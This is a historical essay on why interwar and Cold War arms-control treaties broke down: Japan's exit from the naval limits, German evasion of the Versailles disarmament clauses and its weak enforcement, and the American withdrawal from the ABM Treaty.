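The two years did not help. Time's *Naval Conference Dooms Double Barrels* reported that when the next conference opened in London in December 1935, the chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Nagano, refused to discuss anything until the other powers conceded parity.

On 15 January 1936 each delegation gave its final position. Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, argued that equal fleets would make the parties less equally secure, because a country's safety also depends on its distance from rivals, its coastline, its air and land forces and the possessions it has to defend. The United States had to cover two oceans, and Britain had to defend an empire. Japan could keep its whole fleet at home, so a navy as large as the American one would give it clear superiority in the western Pacific. He proposed instead that all the parties reduce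 their fleets proportionally.

This was a fair description of the geography, but the Japanese navy could make much the same argument from its own side. Davis wanted a ratio that left each side superior in its own waters. The Japanese admirals had never believed that 60 percent gave them that superiority, and the new American ships made them doubt it more.

The Japanese delegation withdrew that day. Its spokesman told reporters that Japan did not want to build up to the British and American level, but that American naval construction up to the treaty limits was causing uneasiness, according to Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws*. Both the Washington limits and the 1930 tonnage limits lapsed on 31 December 1936.

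### Why leave a favourable ratio?

The 5:5:3 ratio allowed Japan a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, a far larger share than it could expect in an open race. Hall (1982) notes in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* that the United States had a larger share of world manufacturing in 1913 than Britain and Germany combined. Its lead over Japan was larger still. In terms of the earlier inequality, Japan's gain from a breakout looked small and the value of mutual restraint looked high.

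The figures for 1941 show what Japan actually got by leaving.

| | Limit under the treaties (US / Japan) | In service in early December 1941 (US / Japan) |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 15 / 9 ships after the 1930 cuts | 17 / 10 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 / 81,000 tons | 7 / 10, several of the Japanese ones small |
| Heavy cruisers | 18 / 12 ships | 18 / 18 |
| Total tonnage, Japan as share of US | 64% | About 70% |

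Japan gained ground at first, mostly in cruisers and carriers. It had built some of the extra heavy cruisers with 6.1-inch guns to qualify as light cruisers, then rearmed them after the limits ended. But the gain would be brief. Congress authorized an increase of about 20 percent in the size of the fleet in 1938, and another 1,325,000 tons in July 1940, after the fall of France. The 1940 increase alone was more than one and a half times the total tonnage that the treaties had allowed Japan. The Japanese navy itself forecast that its strength would fall to about 65 percent of America's in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

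One explanation for the withdrawal is that Japan saw a chance to gain a temporary advantage. Its ratio would fall anyway as the Vinson-Trammell ships entered service, so its leaders may have preferred to leave while they could still get ahead for a few years. There is some evidence for this. In October 1934, before Japan gave notice, the naval staff asked for designs of a battleship with 18-inch guns. The planners expected the United States to be slow to match such a ship because it wanted its battleships to fit through the Panama Canal. Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) links the failure of the London conference to the naval race that led to the attack in 1941.

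The window explains the date of the war better than it explains the withdrawal. By 1941 the forecasts gave Japanese admirals a strong reason to fight soon or not at all. But nobody in 1934 could have known about the American law of 1940, and Grew thought the Japanese navy expected little American building. The forecast ratio averages about 54 percent over 1941 to 1944, ten points worse than the treaty ceilings, so leaving for the sake of the window made sense only if Japan planned to fight during it or the Americans failed to respond. Japan had no settled policy in 1934 of fighting during the window. Expecting the Americans not to respond was a bad guess, though ten years of small American naval budgets had encouraged it.

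Another explanation is that opponents of the treaty took control of Japan's naval policy. This is closest to Asada's account, and the sequence of events fits it well. The general staff lost the argument in 1930, removed the officers who had won it, and got the policy it wanted four years later. When the Privy Council approved the withdrawal, senior officers joyfully sent the news by wireless to squadrons and bases, according to Papers Past's *Denounced by Japan*. The navy had also been trying since the middle of 1933 to regain control of the public debate, according to the chapter *Return to great power competition*.

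The shipbuilding figures fit this explanation too, because Japan's admirals could gain from the end of the limits even though the country's position relative to the United States was going to deteriorate. They got more ships, bigger budgets and a stronger position against the army.

The navy was not solely to blame for Japan's withdrawal. The Foreign Ministry briefly held up the walkout in January 1936, but according to the summary of Grew's telegram in the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, he thought the two ministries disagreed about tactics rather than aims. The Foreign Ministry wanted to avoid blame for a rupture. By then hardly anyone in office was defending the ratio, though after several assassinations it's hard to tell whether officials had been persuaded or were afraid.

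A third explanation, which Dingman leans toward, takes the Japanese statements at face value and treats equal status as the goal. He argues that years of negotiation had turned fleets into measures of national standing, so Japan had to demand parity and the others had to refuse it. He suspects that the British and Americans also refused partly because they believed in their own racial superiority. This explanation is consistent with the claim that Japan did not want to build up to parity, since it holds that Japan wanted the right to do so.

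Simon's formula came closest to testing whether Japan's motive was symbolic. It offered Japan equality of right without equality of ships, and Japan apparently turned it down, which counts against a purely symbolic motive. Status may still have mattered, since recognition in a preamble conceded little and Tokyo may have found it insulting. The boasts in the Japanese press are also hard to reconcile with the view that the demand was about defence. Grew noticed that newspapers were insisting Japan could not defend itself with less than parity while also claiming that its navy could easily beat the American one.

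The capture of policy by the treaty's opponents is the best supported of the three explanations. It explains why Japan accepted 60 percent in 1922 and again in 1930 but refused it in 1934, when the industrial balance still favoured the United States as heavily as before. The opponents could appeal to national status, which the public understood, and American rebuilding meant they had limited time to act. A power shift contributed to the collapse through this domestic struggle, whose winners misjudged how the United States would react.

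### Could the system have survived?

Historians also disagree about whether the treaties were worth saving. Robert Kaufman, one of the critics, argues in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) that the limits encouraged the democracies to neglect their navies while Japan built up to its quota, which weakened deterrence in the Pacific. One objection is that Congress, not the treaty, kept the American fleet below its ceiling before 1934. A defender of Kaufman's view can reply that the treaty made this neglect feel safe.

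Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* is more favourable to the original bargain. She argues that the Washington conference succeeded because it addressed both the ships and the political disputes behind the arms race. Along with the naval treaty, the powers replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance and made an agreement on China. At later conferences, the powers bargained over tonnage while those political understandings decayed.

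The 1934 talks give her some support. Japan's foreign minister had hinted at a nonaggression pact, and the British asked whether it would include assurances about China. Washington told Davis to listen but show no particular interest. After Manchuria, though, it is difficult to imagine a political settlement that both Japan and the United States would have signed.

Maurer sees the ratio as something the two stronger powers imposed, which makes Japan's departure less surprising. In his study of Churchill's economic and naval policy, Maurer (2012) presents Japan's growing navy as a serious strategic challenge to Britain after the war. On this view, the treaties helped established powers manage a rival for as long as the rival's government found the terms acceptable.

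Hall points out that the same treaties handled one power shift well. Britain had ruled the seas for a century but could no longer afford to outbuild the United States. By granting "parity" at Washington, it gave up its supremacy with very little friction. Japan's weaker position was harder to disguise, because a 5:3 ratio made its lower status explicit, while 5:5 let Britain decline and still appear an equal. Hall's own explanation for the breakdown is that the system covered too few countries and technologies.

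### What the 1936 treaty kept

After the walkout, the remaining delegations stayed in London, and the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains limits on individual ships and a system of advance warning, but no ratios or limits on total tonnage, so a party could build as many ships as it liked.

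Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons, and aircraft carriers could not exceed 23,000. The signatories also agreed not to lay down any more heavy cruisers before 1943. Each government had to send the others its building programme within the first four months of the year, followed by the details of each ship. It could not lay a keel until the others had held both for four months. This was useful in a treaty with no cap on numbers, because it gave the other parties some time to respond before construction started.

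The drafters assumed that outsiders might not cooperate, and they wrote several ways to loosen the rules without ending the treaty.

- **Battleship guns.** The limit was 14 inches, but it would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted it by April 1937.
- **Cruisers.** A party that thought cruiser building by any country materially affected its security could resume building larger ones, after telling the others why. They then gained the same right.
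- **Oversized ships built by outside states.** Under Article 25, a party could depart from the limits as far as its security required. It had to state the exact departure it wanted and consult the others, and it could act after three months.
- **War.** A party at war could suspend any obligation if it considered its naval defence materially affected.
- **Other changes of circumstances.** Under Article 26, a party could depart from its declared building programme for that year, again after three months, but not from the limits on ships. Building by another party within the rules did not count as such a change.

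This last exclusion would have ruled out Japan's complaint about the American programme, because a party could not treat a rival's legal growth as an emergency.

Norman H. Davis defended a looser treaty before the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936). He regretted the loss of the tonnage limits but argued that the looser treaty might last longer, since Japan had denounced the Washington treaty for its rigidity. He was partly right, because the looser treaty could adapt when an outside state broke its standards, but only if the parties found out what that state was building.

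Japan refused both the limit on battleship guns and later proposals to exchange information about naval construction, according to the headings in the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941*. The first refusal raised the gun limit to 16 inches. Early in 1938 the three signatories asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and it would not say. They invoked Article 25 and by the end of June had raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. The *Yamato*, which Japan had laid down in November 1937, displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Japan kept her true size secret from foreign navies until well into the war.

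## German evasion of the Versailles limits

Germany gave no notice before breaking the Versailles limits, whereas Japan gave two years' notice before it stopped observing the Washington limits. The German army broke parts of the Versailles treaty in secret from the early 1920s, and Hitler openly rejected the remaining limits in 1935 and 1936. When he announced conscription in March 1935, the German army was still smaller than the French or British one.

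Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, think it more likely that the Allies knew about German violations and did not act than that they failed to notice until it was too late. They base this on a comparison of Allied reports from the time with later research on captured German documents. They also warn that the evidence on illegal training and weapons production is fragmentary, partly because people who violate treaties may avoid keeping records.

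### The limits and the inspectors

The treaty's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (Nuremberg Trials Project, 1919) limited the German army to 100,000 soldiers, of whom no more than 4,000 could be officers. It abolished conscription and the General Staff, forbade any preparation for mobilisation, and banned tanks, armoured cars and poison gas. The navy could have 15,000 men, six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, but no submarines. Germany could have no military aircraft. It also had to keep troops and fortifications out of the Rhineland, including a strip fifty kilometres wide on the river's eastern side.

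The treaty required ordinary soldiers to enlist for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five, to stop Germany from passing large numbers of men through a small army. With 96,000 men below officer rank, about 8,000 would complete their service each year. If each man had served for only one year, the same army could have trained nearly a million in a decade.

But long service also produced a very professional force. Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, made it a core of leaders for a larger army later. Burns and Urquidi conclude that careful recruitment, good command and discipline, which were all legal, added far more to German strength before 1933 than the evasions did.

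Three inter-Allied commissions supervised the disarmament of Germany's army, navy and air force. Under the treaty articles in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, inspectors could go anywhere in the country as often as they wished. The German government had to supply documents and labour and pay the commissions' costs, which came to 21.8 million gold marks for the military commission alone.

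The commissions could inspect but not enforce. If German officials refused to cooperate, the inspectors had to ask higher Allied bodies, mainly the Conference of Ambassadors in Paris, for diplomatic pressure or sanctions. The commissions' authority covered only the clauses with a deadline, about half of Part V, so nobody was clearly responsible for permanent bans such as the one on making tanks. The military commission had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks to cover the whole country. It also arrived late, because the treaty took effect nearly seven months after Germany signed it, and by then hundreds of thousands of weapons had reached civilians.

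Inspectors also had to decide what counted as war material. Nitrogen compounds could go into fertiliser or gunpowder, and General Bingham, who ran the armaments inspections, found that factories made sporting and military rifles with practically the same machinery. Inspectors of AI would have the same problem with computer chips.

Even so, the commissions achieved a lot. By August 1921 the German army had shrunk to 100,000 men. General Nollet, the French head of the military commission, said that by 1923 the Allies had destroyed more war material than Germany had owned at the start of the war. Bingham reported in 1924 that his inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them, though he would not rule out Germany converting them back in wartime.

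France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations. Germany then stopped cooperating with their inspectors, and inspection almost ceased for nearly two years. In 1924 the Allies sent what Time called a virtual ultimatum, giving Germany thirty days to submit to military control and demanding a general inspection. The inspection began that September, and inspectors made almost 800 visits in six weeks. They found that Germany had revived the General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits, and had kept surplus weapons and a militarised police force. The violations soon became public, and the following June the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) carried a Reuters report that the Allied commission had accused Germany of obstruction, of giving young people military training and of hiding arms.

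The Allies responded by keeping their troops in the Cologne zone of the Rhineland past January 1925, when they were due to leave. The delay had some effect. In October, Krupp, Germany's largest arms manufacturer, began to demolish its large gunmaking plants, and the last Allied troops left the zone in January 1926. The Locarno pact of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders and the demilitarised Rhineland, also helped.

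Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in February 1926 that the military commission would leave only when Germany had carried out its remaining obligations (Hansard, 1926). The Allies then agreed to withdraw it on 31 January 1927, although they were still arguing with Germany about fortifications in the east. The Allies wanted 88 of these demolished, Germany offered 20, and the two sides settled on 28 as the commission was leaving. In Hansard's *Peace Treaties Disarmament*, Chamberlain later called the results of inspection in the defeated countries "on the whole satisfactory and adequate". The League of Nations took over responsibility for investigating violations but never inspected Germany.

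### Evasion before 1933

The German army began secret talks with the Soviet Union by 1921. On Soviet territory, it could train and test weapons beyond the reach of Allied inspectors. Its flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, had trained nearly 100 observers by 1930 and about 120 fighter pilots by 1933. These were large numbers for an army that listed only 167 flying officers on active duty in November 1930. The Kama school near Kazan trained tank commanders from 1929 to 1933. Cooperation on gas warfare was less successful, and a factory built near Samara with German money closed in 1925 after disputes with the Soviet authorities.

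The German navy preserved its submarine expertise by subsidising a Dutch engineering company, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw. Krupp set it up in 1922 and staffed it with its own designers from Kiel. A 750-ton submarine built at Cadiz became the model for the later U-25 and U-26, and 250-ton boats built in Finland were prototypes for U-1 to U-24. German officials argued that work by private companies abroad did not violate the letter of the treaty. They may have been right, although the purpose was obviously to get around the ban.

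At home, the army used paramilitary groups as a reserve. The "Black Reichswehr", which posed as a force of labour troops, had somewhere between 20,000 and 80,000 men. The army disbanded it in 1923 after one of its leaders attempted a coup. A border guard in the east eventually had about 45,000 men, many of them recruited from the Stahlhelm, a veterans' association. British intelligence estimated in 1930 that the paramilitary associations could provide two million partly trained men in an emergency. This reserve was the largest violation by number of people, but such figures are unreliable because memberships overlapped and many members had done little more than drill.

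The government had to hide what it spent on all of this. After 1925 the army budgeted nearly ten million marks for flying. According to the historian Francis Carsten, whose research Burns and Urquidi cite, about half went to flying schools, aircraft maintenance and air-raid protection, three million to research and testing, and two million to Lipetsk. Captain Walter Lohmann ran the navy's own secret funds and invested some of the money in a film company. A Berlin newspaper exposed him in 1927, and the defence minister resigned early the next year. There is no reliable total for secret spending.

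Leading members of each cabinet in the 1920s knew in general terms what the army was doing, and some helped, although Seeckt wrote in 1922 that the civilian government must have no official knowledge of the Soviet negotiations. In February 1927, less than a month after the military commission left, the army's new commander, Wilhelm Heye, told the cabinet how many weapons the army had hidden.

The table below separates the skills and designs that Germany preserved from the forces it actually had, using figures from Burns and Urquidi.

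| Field | Preserved skills and designs | Existing forces or stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Lipetsk training; designs from foreign branches of German companies | 70 army aircraft in 1931 |
| Tanks | Prototypes by Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall | 10 tanks in 1931 |
| Submarines | Prototypes built in Spain and Finland | None until 1935 |
| Reserves | Up to two million partly trained men, by a British estimate | About 45,000 eastern border guards |
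| Guns and ammunition | Plans for converting factories | 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces in 1927, with ammunition for one day's battle |

Germany could not have won a war with what the right-hand column lists. Even in March 1933, the army command reported that it had only enough ammunition for fourteen days of fighting against Poland. In 1929 France had more than 350,000 soldiers in Europe and Poland had more than 250,000, so even twice Germany's legal army would have been smaller than either force.

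Germany was able to rearm quickly in the 1930s partly because its evasions of the treaty had kept its engineers working on designs. Krupp delivered its first five production tanks in August 1933 and another hundred in 1934. Aircraft production rose from 30 a month in 1933 to 425 a month in 1936. But design knowledge could not replace trained men or factories. The army was badly short of staff officers when it expanded, and in 1928 the country could make less than half the cartridges that its own mobilisation plans required.

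The inspectors' departure does not seem to have made the evasion worse. Berenice Carroll, who studied the German army's mobilisation plans and feasibility reports, found no significant increase in rearmament after 1927. She points to other restraints. The limits were part of German law, many Germans approved of disarmament, and governments did not want to endanger their foreign policy. Businesses had foreign connections to protect, and large companies such as I.G. Farben refused to help the army develop gas weapons. After 1929 there was also less money. The navy did not build all the large ships it was allowed.

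### Open rearmament

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, but the army grew little in his first year. Germany walked out of the Disarmament Conference in Geneva in October and announced that it would leave the League of Nations. Late that year Hitler secretly ordered a force of 300,000 men in 21 divisions. Since 1925 the army had planned to mobilise that many in wartime, but it lacked the equipment to do so quickly. It had about 170,000 men by the end of the summer of 1934, and a decision that October raised the number to 240,000.

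German leaders also feared that France might occupy the Saar if they violated the treaty too openly. The Saar, a coal-mining region under League administration, was due to vote in January 1935 on whether to rejoin Germany. It returned to Germany on 1 March, and on 9 March Hitler announced that Germany had an air force. A week later he reintroduced conscription and set a new target of 36 divisions, or 550,000 men. From then on he tended to exaggerate German strength instead of hiding it.

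Britain protested, then negotiated the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935, which allowed Germany to build a fleet of up to 35 percent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. Germany could build up to 45 percent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage and could claim parity later. The agreement in effect cancelled the naval clauses of the Treaty of Versailles, which Britain and France had both signed, but Britain had not obtained France's consent.

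The agreement also legalised ships that Hitler had already approved, including twelve submarines and the battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, officially of 26,000 tons each. The British government preferred a ceiling that Germany accepted to a ban it was ignoring. But Germany had so few modern ships that it would need years to reach 35 percent, so the ceiling did little to slow its building in the meantime.

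On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland. Neither Britain nor France used force to remove them, and the last of the Versailles arms limits was gone.

### What the Allies knew

The inspectors missed some things. Germany's cooperation with the Soviet Union did not become public until 1926, four years after the first contract. Burns and Urquidi nevertheless say that the commissions missed many details but no significant evasion. This judgment seems generous to the inspectors, although the forces involved were small.

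After 1927 the Allies relied on military attachés and ordinary intelligence, and learned a great deal from them. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, listed eight kinds of violation. His staff had noticed a section called "Generalstab" (general staff) in the German defence ministry's telephone directory that was missing from the official army list. They estimated that about 7,000 men had received illegal training in 1929. They also knew about arms production for Germany in four other countries and had information on illegal manufacturing at eight German plants.

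Two years later Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British attaché in Berlin, described German units training with anti-tank guns that had wooden barrels but real steel carriages, shields and sights. He thought the army could fit real barrels in a few hours if it had secretly made and stored them.

Neither officer thought Germany was an immediate threat. Milne said its army was "not a menace to the peace of Europe" but believed it was preparing to expand greatly when politics allowed. Marshall-Cornwall considered the violations defensive so far but worried about what they would lead to.

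The French noticed the expansion soon after it began. On 25 October 1933 General Gamelin told the British attaché in Paris that Germany had about 140,000 soldiers and was working toward 21 divisions. Later evidence suggests his troop estimate was quite accurate, though the French probably overestimated Germany's artillery. A few weeks later the French politician Georges Mandel gave parliament a long list of German violations. French military intelligence disputed some of his figures but confirmed much of the rest, even though Mandel apparently had no official source.

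The French therefore knew of the 21-division plan well over a year before Hitler announced conscription. That gave them time to respond, and for most of it Germany had neither the men nor the weapons to fight France. The failure to stop rearmament therefore can't be blamed mainly on a failure to detect it.

### Why they did not respond

Detecting German violations did not always lead to action. In August 1933, France sent the British Foreign Office a dossier on German rearmament for comment. Britain had still not acknowledged it on 22 September, when Prime Minister Daladier raised it with Foreign Secretary John Simon in Paris. In November, Simon explained that examining the evidence might embarrass governments during the disarmament talks. The British ambassador in Paris protested that the War Office already agreed with 90 percent of the dossier.

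In December Simon gave as another reason that British information came from secret sources and would not prove most of the charges in public. France began preparing a case for the League anyway. On 22 January 1934 the Foreign Office instructed its ambassador to warn that this would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently dropped the matter. Three months later the Foreign Office admitted in a memorandum that it had been inclined to take the violations for granted.

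Simon's point about secret sources was convenient for him, but it had some merit. A government that publishes an agent's report may lose the agent, while an inspection commission can publish what it finds without that risk. The Allies may have known almost as much after they withdrew the inspectors in 1927, but they no longer had an official body that could prove it in public.

The Allies disagreed from the start about whether Germany was unable or unwilling to comply. At San Remo in April 1920, the French prime minister, Alexandre Millerand, said that Germany was acting in bad faith, while the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, and his Italian counterpart thought it was struggling to comply. The Allied officers in charge of inspections were also divided. At a conference that June, Lloyd George had "bad faith" changed to "lack of goodwill" in a draft statement. The two views called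 for opposite policies, because more time would help Germany comply if it was struggling but would only help it hide more if it was acting in bad faith.

Allied pressure worked at least some of the time. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, and Germany carried out most of the outstanding terms by the autumn. Keeping troops in Cologne had a similar effect in 1925. But the last Allied troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, more than four years earlier than the treaty required. After that, the Allies could no longer put pressure on Germany by delaying their withdrawal, and would have had to send soldiers back in.

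France also weakened its own case by complaining about minor matters. In 1928 Marshal Foch's military committee protested that three officers had attended a ski championship in the demilitarised zone and that military bands had joined parades there. The British representative replied that such issues now belonged to the League. The Conference of Ambassadors dissolved in 1931, with its members divided over whether it still had any authority.

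British restraint only partly explains France's inaction, because French leaders were themselves divided. In October 1933 General Weygand wanted to give the Germans a spanking ("fessée"), but Gamelin preferred to wait and show strength without provoking them. Some French estimates also exaggerated the danger of acting by counting Nazi paramilitaries as trained soldiers. Marshal Pétain told the government in February 1934 that Germany had 840,000 trained men. When German troops entered the Rhineland two years later, French leaders had detected Germany's violations, but they overestimated its forces and did not realise how much stronger their own army was. This mistake discouraged a response.

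The second explanation is therefore much better, though "would not act" covers several failures. Britain doubted that action was justified, France overestimated what it would take, and neither had a plan that the other would support. Burns and Urquidi argue that either British accommodation or French compulsion might have worked if applied consistently. Nobody can test that, but the combination the Allies used gave Germany grievances without stopping it from rearming.

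### Were the limits weak because they were imposed?

A state that negotiates limits gets something in return, so it has some reason to keep them, but Germany was promised little. The preamble to Part V said that German disarmament would make a general limitation of armaments possible. When other countries did not disarm, Germans could argue that the limits on Germany were unjust, and many people in Britain came to agree. Even Milne, in a report on German violations, called the treaty a "dictate", and Marshall-Cornwall wrote that petty restrictions produced petty evasions. Imposing the terms may have weakened Britain's willingness to enforce them as much as Germany's willingness to comply.

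The dates don't show that imposed limits collapse faster than negotiated ones. The Versailles limits were in force for just over fifteen years before Hitler repudiated them, compared with thirteen for the Washington treaty. Hitler broke the Locarno pact, which Germany had also negotiated, by remilitarizing the Rhineland after about ten years. In April 1939 he denounced the naval agreement that his own government had negotiated less than four years earlier. However, these dates measure how long the limits were in force, not how long they were obeyed, and one government ended all three German commitments. These cases suggest that a negotiated limit may not survive a new government that wants something incompatible with it.

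The Versailles limits were fundamentally weak because they held Germany's forces far below what its industry could support. Fully enforcing the treaty's ban on unauthorised arms production would have meant demolishing much of that industry, so the inspectors only reduced its capacity to make conventional weapons. Germany could therefore rearm whenever it was willing to pay and the Allies were unwilling to stop it. When Hitler took office, Germany's potential strength changed little, but its government now intended to use it, and the Allies had already given up most of their means of enforcement.

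Imposed limits can last much longer under other conditions. *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, on disarming defeated states, also covers the 1947 peace treaty with Finland. The treaty's limits on Finland's armed forces lasted until 1990, when the Finnish government declared most of them void. Finland was far smaller than the Soviet Union, one of the powers that had imposed the terms, and could not hope to outbuild it in arms.

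## American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

The United States was the strongest military power in the world when it gave notice, on 13 December 2001, that it would leave the ABM Treaty. Unlike Japan and Germany, which had rejected limits that stronger states wanted to keep, the United States was leaving a treaty that a weaker state, Russia, wanted to keep but could do little to save. Russia's first response was so mild that leaving seemed to have no drawbacks. Russia and China have since built weapons that can get past missile defences, and analysts disagree about how much the American withdrawal contributed to this.

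### Why missile defences looked dangerous

Although an interceptor can't destroy a city, a treaty against missile defences made sense during the Cold War because each superpower deterred the other by being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. Maurer explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that many strategists therefore classed effective missile defences as offensive weapons, along with missiles fast and accurate enough to destroy an enemy's missiles on the ground. Either could make a government fear that it would lose its deterrent unless it fired first.

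Suppose Arland and Borland have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90 percent of the other's. Arland then builds 200 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of stopping the warhead it targets. If 100 or fewer warheads are coming, Arland can fire two interceptors at each, which leaves a warhead only a 4 percent chance of getting through.

| Borland's attack | Warheads launched | Arriving with no defence | Arriving against 200 interceptors |
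|---|---|---|---|
| First strike | 1,000 | 1,000 | 840 |
| Retaliation after losing 90 percent | 100 | 100 | 4 |

Without interceptors, Arland would suffer 100 nuclear explosions in retaliation even after a very successful surprise attack on Borland, which ought to deter it from attacking. With interceptors, it could expect four explosions. The interceptors would hardly help if Borland attacked first. In a crisis, Arland would therefore have a new reason to strike early, and Borland, knowing this, would have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles.

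Borland could restore its deterrent by building more warheads. To land 100 after a first strike, it would need 260 to survive, because the interceptors would stop 160. If only a tenth of its force survives, it would need 2,600 warheads, 1,600 more than before, to offset 200 interceptors. If it feared that the interceptors worked perfectly, as a cautious government might, it would need 3,000. Submarines, mobile launchers and decoys would be cheaper, but they too would be responses to the defence. The treaty's preamble likewise calls limits on defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

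Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, agrees that the treaty fitted Schelling's idea of stability, but doubts that stability was all the two governments wanted. Both kept improving their offensive missiles through the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks they also used arms control to contain challenges to a world with two dominant powers. If he is right, the treaty lost part of its purpose when the Soviet Union dissolved.

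### What the treaty allowed

Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (full text from the Federation of American Scientists), neither side could build a defence of its whole territory or "provide a base" for one. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area could hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometres. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they would not merge into a regional shield.

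A 1974 protocol reduced the number of areas each country could defend against ballistic missiles to one, according to NTI, an American research organisation on nuclear risks. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose to defend an ICBM field in North Dakota, but shut the site in 1976 after a few months of operation.

The treaty also restricted preparations for a larger defence. The parties could not develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. They could not build rapid-reload launchers or give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop ICBM warheads. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. Large radars take years to build and are easy to see from space, so this rule gave each side advance notice if the other began preparing a nationwide defence.

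Each side checked the other's compliance with satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things from it. A Standing Consultative Commission dealt with doubts about compliance and was also supposed to consider changes in the strategic situation. The two governments therefore had a forum for discussing a power shift, but they could amend the treaty only if both agreed.

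### Two disputes in the 1980s

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing northeast across Soviet territory. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration called it a violation of the ABM Treaty and could have argued that it was a material breach, which would have justified ending the treaty, but stayed in the treaty and kept pressing the complaint. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

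In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles that might include weapons in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned testing space-based defences, but in October 1985 the administration announced a new, broader interpretation. It relied on Article II, which defined an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Under the broad interpretation, Article V covered only those 1972 technologies, so the United States could develop and test lasers and other new devices in space and would need to discuss limits only before deploying them. Under the narrow interpretation, the list gave examples, and the ban covered any system that did the same job.

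The narrow reading was the better one, because a ban on developing space-based defences would have achieved little if it applied only to the kinds of equipment both sides already kept on the ground. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the negotiating and ratification records and rejected the broad reading in 1987. Congress then refused to fund tests that depended on the broad reading. The Reagan administration had already said it would follow the narrow reading in practice, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

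The treaty survived a Soviet violation and an American attempt to reinterpret it mainly because both governments still feared what the other might build. American officials worried that the Soviet Union, which already had a working system around Moscow, could expand that system faster than the United States could build its own. Soviet leaders feared American technology. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev would agree to large cuts in offensive missiles only if SDI stayed in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

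### From amendment to withdrawal

After 1991, only Russia still had reason to fear that the other side would build a national missile defence. Russia's economy shrank by about two-fifths between 1990 and 1998, and its government could barely maintain the forces it had inherited, let alone build such a defence, while American technology continued to improve.

The end of the Soviet Union also left it unclear who the other party to the ABM Treaty was. In 1997 the United States signed an agreement making Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joint successors. It also signed agreements that separated permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from banned defences against long-range ones. President Clinton never sent these agreements to the Senate, where opponents of the treaty hoped to defeat them and then declare the treaty dead.

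Congress was becoming more worried about missile attacks from smaller states. In July 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran might be able to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to try. The following month North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The Senate passed its version of the National Missile Defense Act by 97 votes to 3, and Clinton signed the act in July 1999. It made it American policy to deploy a defence against limited attacks "as soon as is technologically possible".

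Clinton tried to fit such a defence into an amended treaty. His plan started with 100 interceptors in Alaska. The treaty allowed that number, but not in Alaska and not to defend the whole country. Russia refused because it feared that the radars and other infrastructure for 100 interceptors could later support many more. In September 2000, after failed tests, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

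President George W. Bush wanted freedom to test a much wider range of missile defences. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), he gave six months' notice of withdrawal after failing to get Russia's approval for tests that the treaty prohibited. His government had also repeatedly asked Russia to withdraw jointly with the United States. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and two days later crews broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska.

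In hindsight, Russia's refusal to amend the treaty seems to have left it worse off. Clinton's proposed amendment would have kept a cap on interceptors and the ban on space weapons, and Russia ended up with neither. Chadefaux's theory of bargaining over future power predicts this kind of deal, but Moscow had little reason to trust that Washington wouldn't seek further amendments.

### The official arguments

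The withdrawal clause required Washington to say which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. In its notice, published in the State Department's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001), Washington said that various states and non-state groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It concluded that it had to defend its territory, its forces abroad and its allies. The same notice described relations with Russia as cooperative.

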